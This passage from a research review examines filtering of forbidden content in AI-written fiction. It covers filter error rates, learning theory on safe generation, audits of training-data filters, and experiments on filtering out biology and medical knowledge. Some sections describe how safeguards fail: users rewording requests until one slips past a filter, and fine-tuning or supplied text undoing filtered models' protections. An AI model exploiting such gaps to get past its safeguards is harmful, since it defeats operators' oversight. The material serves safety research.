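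Redrawing also makes misses much more common in scenes where e is high. In a scene where 95% of drafts are forbidden, the same filter lets through 475 of 9,500 forbidden drafts and 490 of 500 permitted ones. With redrawing, almost half of the passages shown are therefore forbidden, compared with about one in 2,000 in ordinary scenes. If the operator blocked flagged drafts without redrawing, the user would see a forbidden passage in fewer than 5% of turns. Each redraw is another chance for a forbidden draft to get through, so an operator with an imperfect filter should limit the number of attempts.

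All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely within a story. A filter that doesn't recognise a euphemism in chapter two won't recognise it in chapter three either. Suppose one story in ten has a miss rate of 1% per passage and the others have none. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that a story of 500 passages contains a miss is 10% instead of 39%, and the affected stories contain five misses each on average. Whatever the dependence between errors, an average miss rate of 0.1% means half a miss per 500-passage story on average, and the chance of at least one miss can't exceed that average, so it is at most 50%.

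False alarms also cluster, so they affect a few writers badly and most writers very little. If all the false alarms behind the 0.5% rate fell on a tenth of writers, such as those who write about war, each of them would lose about ten permitted passages in 200, and everyone else would lose none. An operator who looked only at the average might think the filter was working well.

Adding a second filter, the usual remedy, also helps less when the two filters' errors are dependent. Two independent filters that each miss 5% of forbidden passages would together miss 0.25%. If both fail on the same euphemisms, the pair still misses up to 5%. A user who rewords a request until something gets through changes the miss rate, so an average over ordinary stories no longer describes what that user will see.

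### Learning from examples which texts are valid

The discussion so far has taken the filter and its error rates as given. The mathematical work starts earlier, with a program that has to learn which texts are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe this learning problem as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They call any infinite set of texts a "language", such as all English sentences or all the stories that satisfy one operator's rules. The program has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program can check whether a given text belongs to a given candidate.

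An adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its texts one at a time, in any order, so that every text eventually appears. At each turn, the program must produce a text the adversary hasn't yet shown, and it gets no feedback. The program succeeds, or "generates in the limit", if after some finite number of turns every text it produces belongs to K.

In an older version of the game, a program must eventually name the right language. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no program can do so for every list of candidates, even fairly simple ones. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow it, and they are few. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable list.

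The difference between identifying a language and generating strings from it is easiest to see with two candidates, one containing all strings of letters and the other only those of even length. A program that has seen a thousand even-length strings can't be sure which language they come from, since an odd-length string may still appear. But it can write even-length strings forever, and they will be valid in both languages. The general method is similar. It keeps the candidates that fit the examples so far and moves towards ones contained in the others, so that its output is valid whichever is correct.

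This caution makes the output narrower and narrower. A program that couldn't determine whether the rules allowed murder could avoid breaking them by writing only about gardens. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this problem and asked whether a program could be valid and still cover the whole language.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most lists of candidates, a program can't have both consistency and breadth. A program is consistent if the probability that it can write anything invalid, or repeat its training examples, falls to zero as its training sample grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can write every valid text it hasn't seen approaches one. Lack of breadth is called mode collapse. The paper assumes that training examples are random samples rather than an adversary's choices, which is closer to how developers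 train models, and its result covers any program that writes one token at a time.

The proof relies on Gold's game. If the texts a program could write eventually matched K exactly, one could test texts against the program and use the answers to work out which candidate K was. For most lists nobody can work that out, so no such program exists for those lists. However, consistency and breadth are possible together for every countable list if the program sees invalid texts, labelled as such, alongside the valid ones. Developers have examples of that kind, since post-training uses answers that people have marked as bad, but their supply is limited, while the theorem allows it to grow without end.

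Breadth in this sense is also extremely strict, because a program that could write every valid story but one would fail. A fairer measure is the share of the language that a program covers. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, rank the texts of K in a fixed order, by frequency or importance, and count how many of the first n the program eventually writes. For any list of candidates, some program reaches one half by this measure. No program can guarantee more, because it gets no credit for texts the adversary reveals first, and the adversary can reveal every second text before the program writes it.

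High average coverage can still leave large gaps. For example, if we delete a run of k + 1 whole numbers starting at 2^k, for every k, the deleted share shrinks towards zero, but the runs get longer without limit. Kleinberg and Wei call such gaps sparse holes, and they prove that for some lists, every program that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large ones. For stories, this would mean a model that covers fiction well overall but hardly ever writes a particular kind, such as tragedies set in hospitals.

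A follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), places texts in a space with several dimensions, much as language models represent similar texts by nearby points. In this space, a program that does as well as possible for one candidate language may have to do worse for another, so its designer must decide which candidates matter most. These results describe worst cases, and measuring how much variety real models lose takes experiments. But they show that avoiding every error can reduce variety even when the program is well designed.

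### Safe generation

In the original game a text is wrong only because it lies outside K. An operator who filters stories has a different problem, since a forbidden story may be perfectly good fiction. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, therefore let the adversary pick two languages, K for the valid texts and H for the harmful ones. The program may write only texts from

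K \ H = everything in K that isn't also in H

The adversary reveals labelled texts from both languages. A text labelled K may still be harmful, because the adversary can show it later with the label H. The program must eventually write only new texts from K \ H. If K \ H is finite, the program must eventually print a stop symbol instead.

Their first theorem is about naming the safe set, not writing from it. The proof uses whole numbers in place of texts. Let K be all the whole numbers, positive and negative. H always contains zero and the positive even numbers, and it may also contain some or all of the negative numbers. The adversary plays as follows:

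1. It reveals every whole number as a member of K, bit by bit, and zero and the positive even numbers as members of H. So far, the safe set could well be the positive odd numbers plus all the negative numbers.
2. If the program never guesses this set, the adversary leaves H as it is, and the program has failed.
3. If the program does guess it, the adversary reveals that −1 is harmful. The guess is now wrong, and the new natural guess is the positive odd numbers plus everything from −2 downwards.
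4. When the program guesses that, the adversary reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on.

Either the program eventually gets stuck on a wrong answer, or it goes on forever. If it goes on forever, every negative number turns out to be harmful, so the safe set contains only the positive odd numbers and the program has made infinitely many wrong guesses. Giving the program harmful examples doesn't prevent this, because the adversary can always withhold the decisive one until after the guess.

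However, writing safely is easy in this example. The positive odd numbers are safe whatever the adversary does, so a program that printed 1, 3, 5 and so on, skipping the ones already shown, would never make a mistake. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that anyone can learn exactly where the line between permitted and forbidden stories runs, but not to doubt that a model can stay on the permitted side.

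Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that a safe generator could solve Gold's impossible problem of naming a language from examples. To test whether language A lies entirely inside language B, one can give the generator A as the valid language and B as the harmful one. If it eventually prints the stop symbol, A has no texts, or at most finitely many, outside B. If it writes a text that is in A but not in B, A isn't inside B. By repeating this test for every pair, one could sort the candidates that fit the examples from smallest to largest and name the smallest. Because naming the language is impossible in general, they conclude that safe generation is too.

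The last step of this argument has a gap, because knowing which candidates contain which others isn't enough to identify the right one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate Gold's result with sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. It is easy to see which of these sequences contain which others, but identifying the right one is still impossible. If K is all the whole numbers, each smaller candidate is eventually ruled out, but there are infinitely many of them, so another can always take its place at the top of the list.

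The conclusion still holds because the same work also contains a direct proof. The adversary acts as if plenty of safe texts remained, and reveals more of both languages whenever the program writes one. If the program keeps writing, H turns out to cover all of K, so the program should have stopped. If it stops early, the adversary leaves the remaining texts safe, which makes stopping the mistake.

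That proof depends on requiring the program to recognise when nothing safe is left to write. This rarely matters for fiction, because infinitely many harmless stories remain whatever an operator forbids, and the program can steer a story away from a forbidden scene even just before it begins.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe generation is possible whenever every pairing of a candidate K with a candidate H leaves infinitely many safe texts. The program cautiously picks a small candidate for K, the valid texts, and a large one for H, the harmful texts, then writes only texts that are in the first but not the second. Safe generation is also possible if K and H share only finitely many texts, because once the adversary has shown all of those, every new text from K is safe. This condition doesn't hold for stories, since anyone can turn a forbidden story into a new one by adding a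 sentence. Safe generation is possible, too, if the program can eventually identify both languages and has some way to tell whether K contains anything outside H. No computer program can determine this in every case, for the same reason that none can always predict whether another program will finish.

According to the theory, a program can mostly write safe stories, but they will be timid. A program that avoids everything that could plausibly count as harmful will leave out the bigoted guard, the poisoned duke and probably bedroom scenes as well. Anastasopoulos and colleagues draw the practical lesson that narrow definitions of harm are much easier to satisfy than broad ones. Their example of an easy rule is a ban on every text that contains the word "bomb". Even that rule would make it harder to write a war novel.

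### How much a few errors change

Most of these theorems require errors to stop completely at some point. A language model that can sample any token in its vocabulary never meets that requirement, because it gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The useful question for a real model is how often it errs, and several papers from 2026 examine what changes when a program can keep making occasional mistakes.

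In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank texts by plausibility and give each one a deadline by which a program must write it to get credit. They prove that for some lists of candidates, any program that eventually stops making errors covers a share of zero, however generous the deadlines, because it is too cautious for too long. If errors may continue at a rate that falls towards zero, a program can again cover one half, provided the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. For example, if the text ranked i is due by turn i², the error rate at turn t can fall to zero, but only more slowly than 1/√t.

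An operator who accepts a rare slip in the depiction of a sword fight can allow far more kinds of sword fight than one who accepts none. No operator would accept even a rare slip into sexual content involving minors, so rules of that kind should reduce variety the most among stories that come close to breaking them.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found that for any permanent error rate above zero, they could construct a collection of languages that a program can handle at that rate but no lower. These collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could hold all their members. The rules that people can write down in a finite text are countable, so this result matters little to an operator with a written policy.

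The encouraging theorems deserve the same suspicion, because a program that eventually stops making mistakes may take a very long time to do so. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) consider languages that contain every text except a finite set of exceptions. Generation in the limit is possible here, since the exceptions run out. But for any number of turns, the exceptions could be exactly the texts that the program writes in those turns. A program with this guarantee could therefore write a story of 500 passages in which all 500 are forbidden. Li, Raman and Tewari propose instead to count mistakes over a fixed number of turns, and to require that the worst-case share of mistakes fall towards zero as the number of turns grows.

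*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) describes a program that makes at most log₂ N mistakes when there are N candidate languages. The program starts by giving each candidate one vote, and it writes the text that gets the most votes. After each turn, it drops the candidates that the new example rules out and doubles the votes of each remaining candidate that would count the program's last text as a mistake. The true language's votes double with every real mistake but can never exceed N, which limits the number of mistakes to log₂ N. With 1,000 candidate rulebooks, the program makes at most nine mistakes, however long the story is.

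The calculation assumes that the program can determine what each rulebook permits, which is often the hardest part in fiction. An operator might know which rulebook applies and still be unsure whether a scene, such as one with the bigoted guard, breaks it.

A similar argument applies to factual errors. Earlier proofs had shown that no language model can avoid false statements on every one of infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this, but prove that with enough good training data the probability of a false statement can be made arbitrarily small. They conclude that the earlier proofs can't explain the errors people see in practice. The same reasoning should apply to forbidden content, but a small average probability covers the inputs that people usually send, and a user who steers a story towards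 a forbidden scene is sending unusual ones. The average is therefore least informative about these high-e scenes.

A separate filter can also fail in the worst case. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model. Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody can solve in much less than a set amount of computing time. Ball and colleagues built the models for the proofs and concede that they may behave in contrived ways, so the results rule out a filter that works for every possible model but leave open a good filter for a particular one. They also point out that output filters are trivial to build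 when harm is easy to recognise. An explicit sex scene is usually easy to recognise, unlike their example of a business plan with a subtle recommendation to exclude certain clients.

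## What training-data filters remove

Developers who want to keep a subject out of a model's stories can start by filtering it out of the training data. Researchers audit this filtering by comparing a text collection before and after filtering, or by having people read what a filter flagged. These audits avoid the expense of training a model, but without a trained model they can't show whether the removed text would have affected one.

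### How the filters work

Some fiction is left out of training data before any filtering takes place. The research group EleutherAI considered adding fan fiction to *The Pile* (2021), its 800-gigabyte training collection, but left it out because other text was easier to obtain. It also rejected Literotica, a site for short erotic stories, partly because these would then have been the collection's only short fiction and might have biased the model. Archive of Our Own, which now holds more than 15 million works, has restricted crawlers since 2022 and also blocks Common Crawl, according to *FicSim*.

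For the text they do collect, developers use address lists, word lists and classifiers. Suppose that a novel on the web contains this sentence:

"Dick, the miller's son, trembled with fear as he led his ass past the army camp."

A web-address filter runs first because it can drop a site before anyone extracts the text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes this step for ELMOD, a small German model for phones. The filter used UT1, a public list of sites in categories such as adult content, malware and fake news. If Dick's story is on a site that also publishes erotica, and UT1 classes the site as adult, the filter removes every story there.

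Word-list filters check the text itself for banned words. When Google's researchers built C4, a widely used web collection, they removed every page with a match in the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", often called the Shutterstock list. Both "dick" and "ass" are on it, so a whole novel posted on one page would be removed even if it used them only for a man's name and a donkey. Arnett and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of historical newspapers, where "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal.

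When one match removes a whole document, long documents are much more likely to be removed than short ones. If each sentence in a harmless document has a one in 1,000 chance of matching the filter, a 20-sentence news story has a 2% chance of removal (1 − 0.999^20), and a 5,000-sentence novel has a 99% chance.

A classifier scores each text from 0 to 1, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on online forum comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.3 would remove a passage that scores 0.5, but one who sets it at 0.9 would keep it. Arnett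 and colleagues found that a classifier made for modern web text scored older writing too high when it contained words like "fear" and "army", so Dick's sentence might well score too high.

All three kinds of filter also miss some content. An erotic story full of euphemisms, on a site that isn't on any blocklist, would get past the first two and possibly the third. Because Perspective scores text for rude and hostile language, a politely worded scene in which the apothecary's apprentice poisons the duke could get a low score, while a single line from the bigoted guard might get a high one.

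The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes the making of an open collection of three trillion tokens. Soldaini and colleagues trained one classifier to detect hate and another to detect "NSFW" ("not safe for work", mostly sexual or obscene) content, then deleted individual sentences from web pages if they scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the lower threshold also caught sentences with only a trace of whatever the classifiers reacted to. Soldaini and colleagues chose 0.4 because they needed the text, and said they would be stricter in future versions.

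Deleting sentences keeps the rest of the document, but it can remove the middle of a love scene. For Reddit data, Soldaini and colleagues used a cruder method, dropping posts that their writers had labelled "over 18" and everything from 26,123 forums that were banned or counted as NSFW. A forum counted as NSFW if more than 10% of its posts were tagged that way, so a writing forum where only a minority of stories were explicit could have lost all its stories.

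Soldaini and colleagues mention only a language filter and the removal of duplicate titles for the roughly 56,000 books in Dolma from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright works. Filtering could therefore remove the bloodiest sentences from a murder scene on a modern website but leave a similar scene in a Victorian novel intact. But the books supplied only 0.2% of Dolma's tokens. The team avoided Books3, a large collection of more recent books, because of lawsuits over copyright.

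### What a toxicity threshold does to fiction

Toxicity filters remove a far larger share of fiction than of most other writing. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) divided a 339-billion-token collection into 2,000-token samples and scored them for toxicity with Perspective. Only 4.14% of the samples scored 0.5 or more. The figure was 18% for BookCorpus2, a set of books by unpublished authors, and 11% for Stories, a set of web pages chosen because they resemble stories. It was under 1% for Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code.

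These figures are enough to work out how a threshold of 0.5 changes fiction's share of the data. If fiction starts with a share s, and the filter removes a fraction f of the fiction and a fraction t of the whole collection, then

new share = s × (1 − f)/(1 − t)

Suppose that 5% of the collection is fiction like BookCorpus2, and that the filter removes 18% of that fiction and 4.14% of the whole collection. Fiction's share then falls to 4.3%. If the fiction is more like Stories, its share falls to 4.6%. Most of the fiction would remain in both cases, but in the first, fiction would make up about 22% of everything the filter removed.

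The change in share understates the loss, because the filter removes every passage that scores above the threshold rather than a random selection. A novel of 130,000 tokens makes 65 samples, and at the average rate for BookCorpus2 the filter would remove about 12 of them, presumably those in which people swear, threaten each other or have sex. To avoid such losses, Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed labelling the high-scoring passages for the model instead of deleting them.

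Longpre and colleagues found that books in the Pile had the highest toxicity scores of any category, but were also the longest and most readable documents and contained high-quality text. Across the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had better text quality on average than those with low scores. A developer who filters out toxic text on the assumption that it is badly written will therefore remove some of the better prose.

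Both sets of figures come from classifiers alone. Longpre and colleagues note that "toxic" in their work means only that a document triggered the classifier, regardless of how a human reader would judge it. So it is unclear how many of the flagged BookCorpus2 samples (18%) contain anything an operator would forbid.

### Filters tested on web pages

Two audits have compared several filters on the same web text. For one of them, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl. A program found the names of people in the documents and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed. Their "post-colonial" groups include people from former colonies and minorities such as African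 Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (threshold 0.8) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
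| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters, which target harmful content, removed women's names more often than men's, with small exceptions. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, and many of the removed sentences may have come from pages that the developers meant to exclude. But the filters remove sentences about a performer's career as readily as they remove advertisements.

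The last two filters are quality filters, which keep text that resembles an approved source. They removed the most text by far, yet they were worse than chance at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those the other filters had flagged. The OpenWebText filter, which favours pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

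The harm filters also differed in what they flagged. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The HateBase list is supposed to catch slurs, but one of its most frequent matches was "married to", an ordinary phrase in novels.

Stranisci and Hardmeier used no human judges, but Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues added two the following June in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). They tested three guardrails, which are programs that check prompts and outputs, and four training-data filters: the two word lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it.

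The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept called a young lesbian and a drag queen the most compelling characters in a work. Another, which Dolma's classifier was the only filter to flag, explained how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. Filters that remove such sentences would also make mistakes in fiction, which often includes gay characters and blood.

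However, 88.5% isn't a false-alarm rate for ordinary web text, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be hard cases. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but since they kept most sentences, they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. They also had no operator's rules to apply. They would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it could make sex workers less visible, but would have removed a similar one for webcam performers. Both would break an operator's rule against sexual advertising.

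The four filters let both advertisements through, along with one for cannabis sweets. To look for more misses, Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. Many of these flags were for privacy or copyright, which the filters weren't designed to detect, but one guardrail flagged 2,948 sentences as hateful or otherwise toxic. The students disagreed with most of the guardrails' flags, so these numbers don't reliably show how much unsafe text the filters missed.

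Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the Shutterstock list matched 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. The list also matched 99% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8% of them. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how much of all writing about these groups is removed. They also don't show whose writing is removed, but Arnett and colleagues cite earlier work which found that blocking pornography also reduces the amount of text in African American English.

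### Novels and fan fiction

No one appears to have published an audit in which readers judged what a toxicity or sexual-content filter removed from novels or fan fiction. The two audits of web pages don't show how these filters affect fiction. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with a Wikidata entry, so a story about invented people would hardly affect their results, and the later audit has no separate figures for fiction.

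The most closely related study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), examines a quality filter. The researchers rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3 as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as the contrast, and used it to score books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels, and even lower than the amateur books in BookCorpus, which the researchers class as fan fiction.

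The researchers also scored articles from American school newspapers. Those from rural areas and from places with fewer graduates scored lower, and opinion pieces scored five percentage points lower if they used "I", "we" or "you". These words are common in plays and first-person stories, though the researchers didn't test whether they explain the low scores for drama.

Arnett and colleagues had a language model use their scale from 0 to 3 to rate 250,000 samples from American public-domain books, some of which were presumably fiction, and as many samples from newspapers. Violence received more ratings above zero than any kind of prejudice, because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones on only a handful of passages.

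One proposal is for developers to delete less by keeping mildly objectionable texts with a content warning and having a model rewrite the worst ones. This would save more of a history book than of a novel, since rewriting a villain's dialogue may remove what makes the character a villain.

Archive of Our Own would be a good source of stories for the missing audit, because its writers label their work in detail. Researchers could run a filter on stories with and without a label for explicit sex or graphic violence, then ask readers about those where the filter's result doesn't match the label.

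### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit a filter only if they know what it is. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open. In the early 2020s several teams published their filters, and some also published the data before and after filtering. More recent reports tend to describe filtering in only a sentence or two, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

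Reports from 2026 are still vague about sexual content. Google's policies for its Gemma 4 models forbid sexually explicit output, but its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions removing only "certain personal information and other sensitive data" from the training data. Google may have removed explicit fiction, or kept it and relied on later training to stop the models from writing it.

The American company Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that it filtered NSFW content out of the training data for Beam, its first open-weight model. The report doesn't define NSFW, give a filtering threshold, or disclose how much text the company removed. The filter could have removed only pornographic spam, or it could have also removed sex scenes from literary novels.

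Reflection gives much more detail about quality filtering. It cut its general English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion by removing near-duplicates, applying simple rules and running a quality classifier. It found that the standard rules for web text would have discarded 80–88% of the mathematics, code and science pages it wanted, so it wrote separate rules for those subjects. It wrote none for fiction, which stayed with the general English pages. There, the rules removed 68% of the tokens left after deduplication, and the classifier removed 55% of the remainder. Much of the removed text was probably junk, but Reflection doesn't report how much fiction was removed.

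Reflection tested the classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects, presumably to make sure it didn't mistake an unpleasant subject for bad writing. For future models, Reflection plans separate detectors for individual harms.

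## What happens to a model trained on filtered text

To find out how filtering changes what a model can write, researchers train two or more models that differ only in their training data and give them the same tests. To limit the cost, most of these experiments use models with at most a few billion parameters (weights), far fewer than commercial models have.

### Removing facts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To build the filter, they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The strict version dropped every document with two or more of these terms, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage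 with more specialised text. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, and dropped only 4.96% in that stage. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The test consisted of questions about harmless biology that is closely related to the dangerous kind. Always picking the longest answer to the original multiple-choice questions gave a score of 46%, when chance is 25%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer without showing it the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On general tests of knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

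The effects of filtering also survived an attempt to undo them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 305 million tokens of the risky biology, adjusting the weights 10,000 times, once after each small batch of text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It soon stopped working even when the retraining text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the risky biology.

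The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and somebody who can run 100 steps can usually run many more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is getting good data to retrain on, since the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument doesn't apply to most forbidden fiction, because someone teaching a filtered model to write erotica could download thousands of stories for free.

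Filtering also can't stop a model from using facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that anyone could answer by reading a particular research abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a supplied abstract.

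A model trained on filtered text can still write a scene in which an apothecary's apprentice explains a recipe for a poison, if the user pastes in the recipe. This does little harm, because the user already had it. It also helps honest writers, since a novelist working on a plague thriller can supply the research that the model lacks.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology as well as filtering out the true kind. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

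### Cutting tokens instead of documents

A filter can act on individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove a model's knowledge of it without damaging its grasp of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They trained one series on all the text and another with the medical documents removed. For two more series, a classifier marked medical tokens. In the "loss masking" series, the marked tokens stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the "removal" series, a placeholder replaced them.

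Rathi and Radford express the damage as a slowdown in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. They base the slowdown on a model's loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

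For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. The slowdown doesn't measure how fast the model writes or how much compute an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge, which Rathi and Radford measured separately. To bring the largest model back to the unfiltered level, an attacker needed about 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens as after unlearning.

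Other tests confirmed the loss of knowledge. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A judging model rated the token-filtered models' free-form answers to health questions at least ten times lower for correctness. One of these models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Filtering out tokens preserves more harmless text than filtering out documents, because medical text often appears in small pieces inside documents about something else. One article in the data is about hydroponic farming and mentions salmonella in passing. A document filter can either keep the article, which lets the model learn a little medicine, or delete it, which also removes everything about farming. Suppose that 100 such articles have 1,000 tokens each, 20 of them medical. To remove the 2,000 medical tokens, a document filter has to delete all 100,000 tokens,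 98% of which are harmless. A perfect token filter would delete only the 2,000 medical tokens.

Real token filters aren't perfect. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, but token filtering still kept its advantage. They trained models of 521 million parameters, filtering from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two methods made a model equally bad at medicine, the token-filtered one was better at biology. Token filtering still made the largest models slightly worse at biology, but not noticeably worse at other nonmedical subjects.

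For fiction, the amount of text a token filter saves would depend on how thinly the forbidden content is spread. A detective novel with one page about a poison could stay in the collection with a few gaps. In an explicit love scene, nearly every sentence might be marked, so the token filter would remove most of the scene, as a cruder filter would. The filtering could also leave gaps in the model's own stories. It might describe a hospital corridor convincingly and then have the doctor say nonsensical things about bone cysts.

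### Removing a manner

Most toxicity filters target how things are said more than any set of facts. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues tested how these filters affect a model by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, some on versions of the web collection C4 with high-scoring documents on Perspective removed. They then trained each model briefly on the test tasks before evaluating it.

The table shows how scores on question-answering tests changed relative to the model trained on everything, in percent.

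| Documents removed | Text left | All questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 | +3.8 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −1.4 |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were the worst at recognising toxic text. The models trained on data with the least toxic documents removed were the best at recognising it.

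Strict filters leave less text to learn from, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may have lowered the question-answering scores. But having less text can't easily explain the first row, where the model improved despite losing 8% of its training text. The differences could also be due to chance, because many are only a point or two and the team, with 28 models for the whole project, could train only about one per setting.

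In another series of experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from the Pile. Without books, which made up about 7% of the data, toxic output fell by 6.2%, recognition of toxicity by 1.3% and the average score on questions by 2.7%. Removing social media, a much smaller source, hardly changed toxic output. An operator who wanted polite text could make output somewhat less toxic by dropping books, but would lose the source that matters most for fiction. Yet the model without books did 1% better on questions about books, so those questions evidently don't test much of what a model learns from novels.

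Filtering for quality made models better at answering most questions, but it also made them more toxic and lowered their scores on questions about books, by 6.7% with the strictest filter.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people use a base model directly, so a model's toxicity matters more after its developer has tried to make it polite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that a model would be easier to correct if it had seen plenty of toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text from C4, a fairly clean dataset, and added varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

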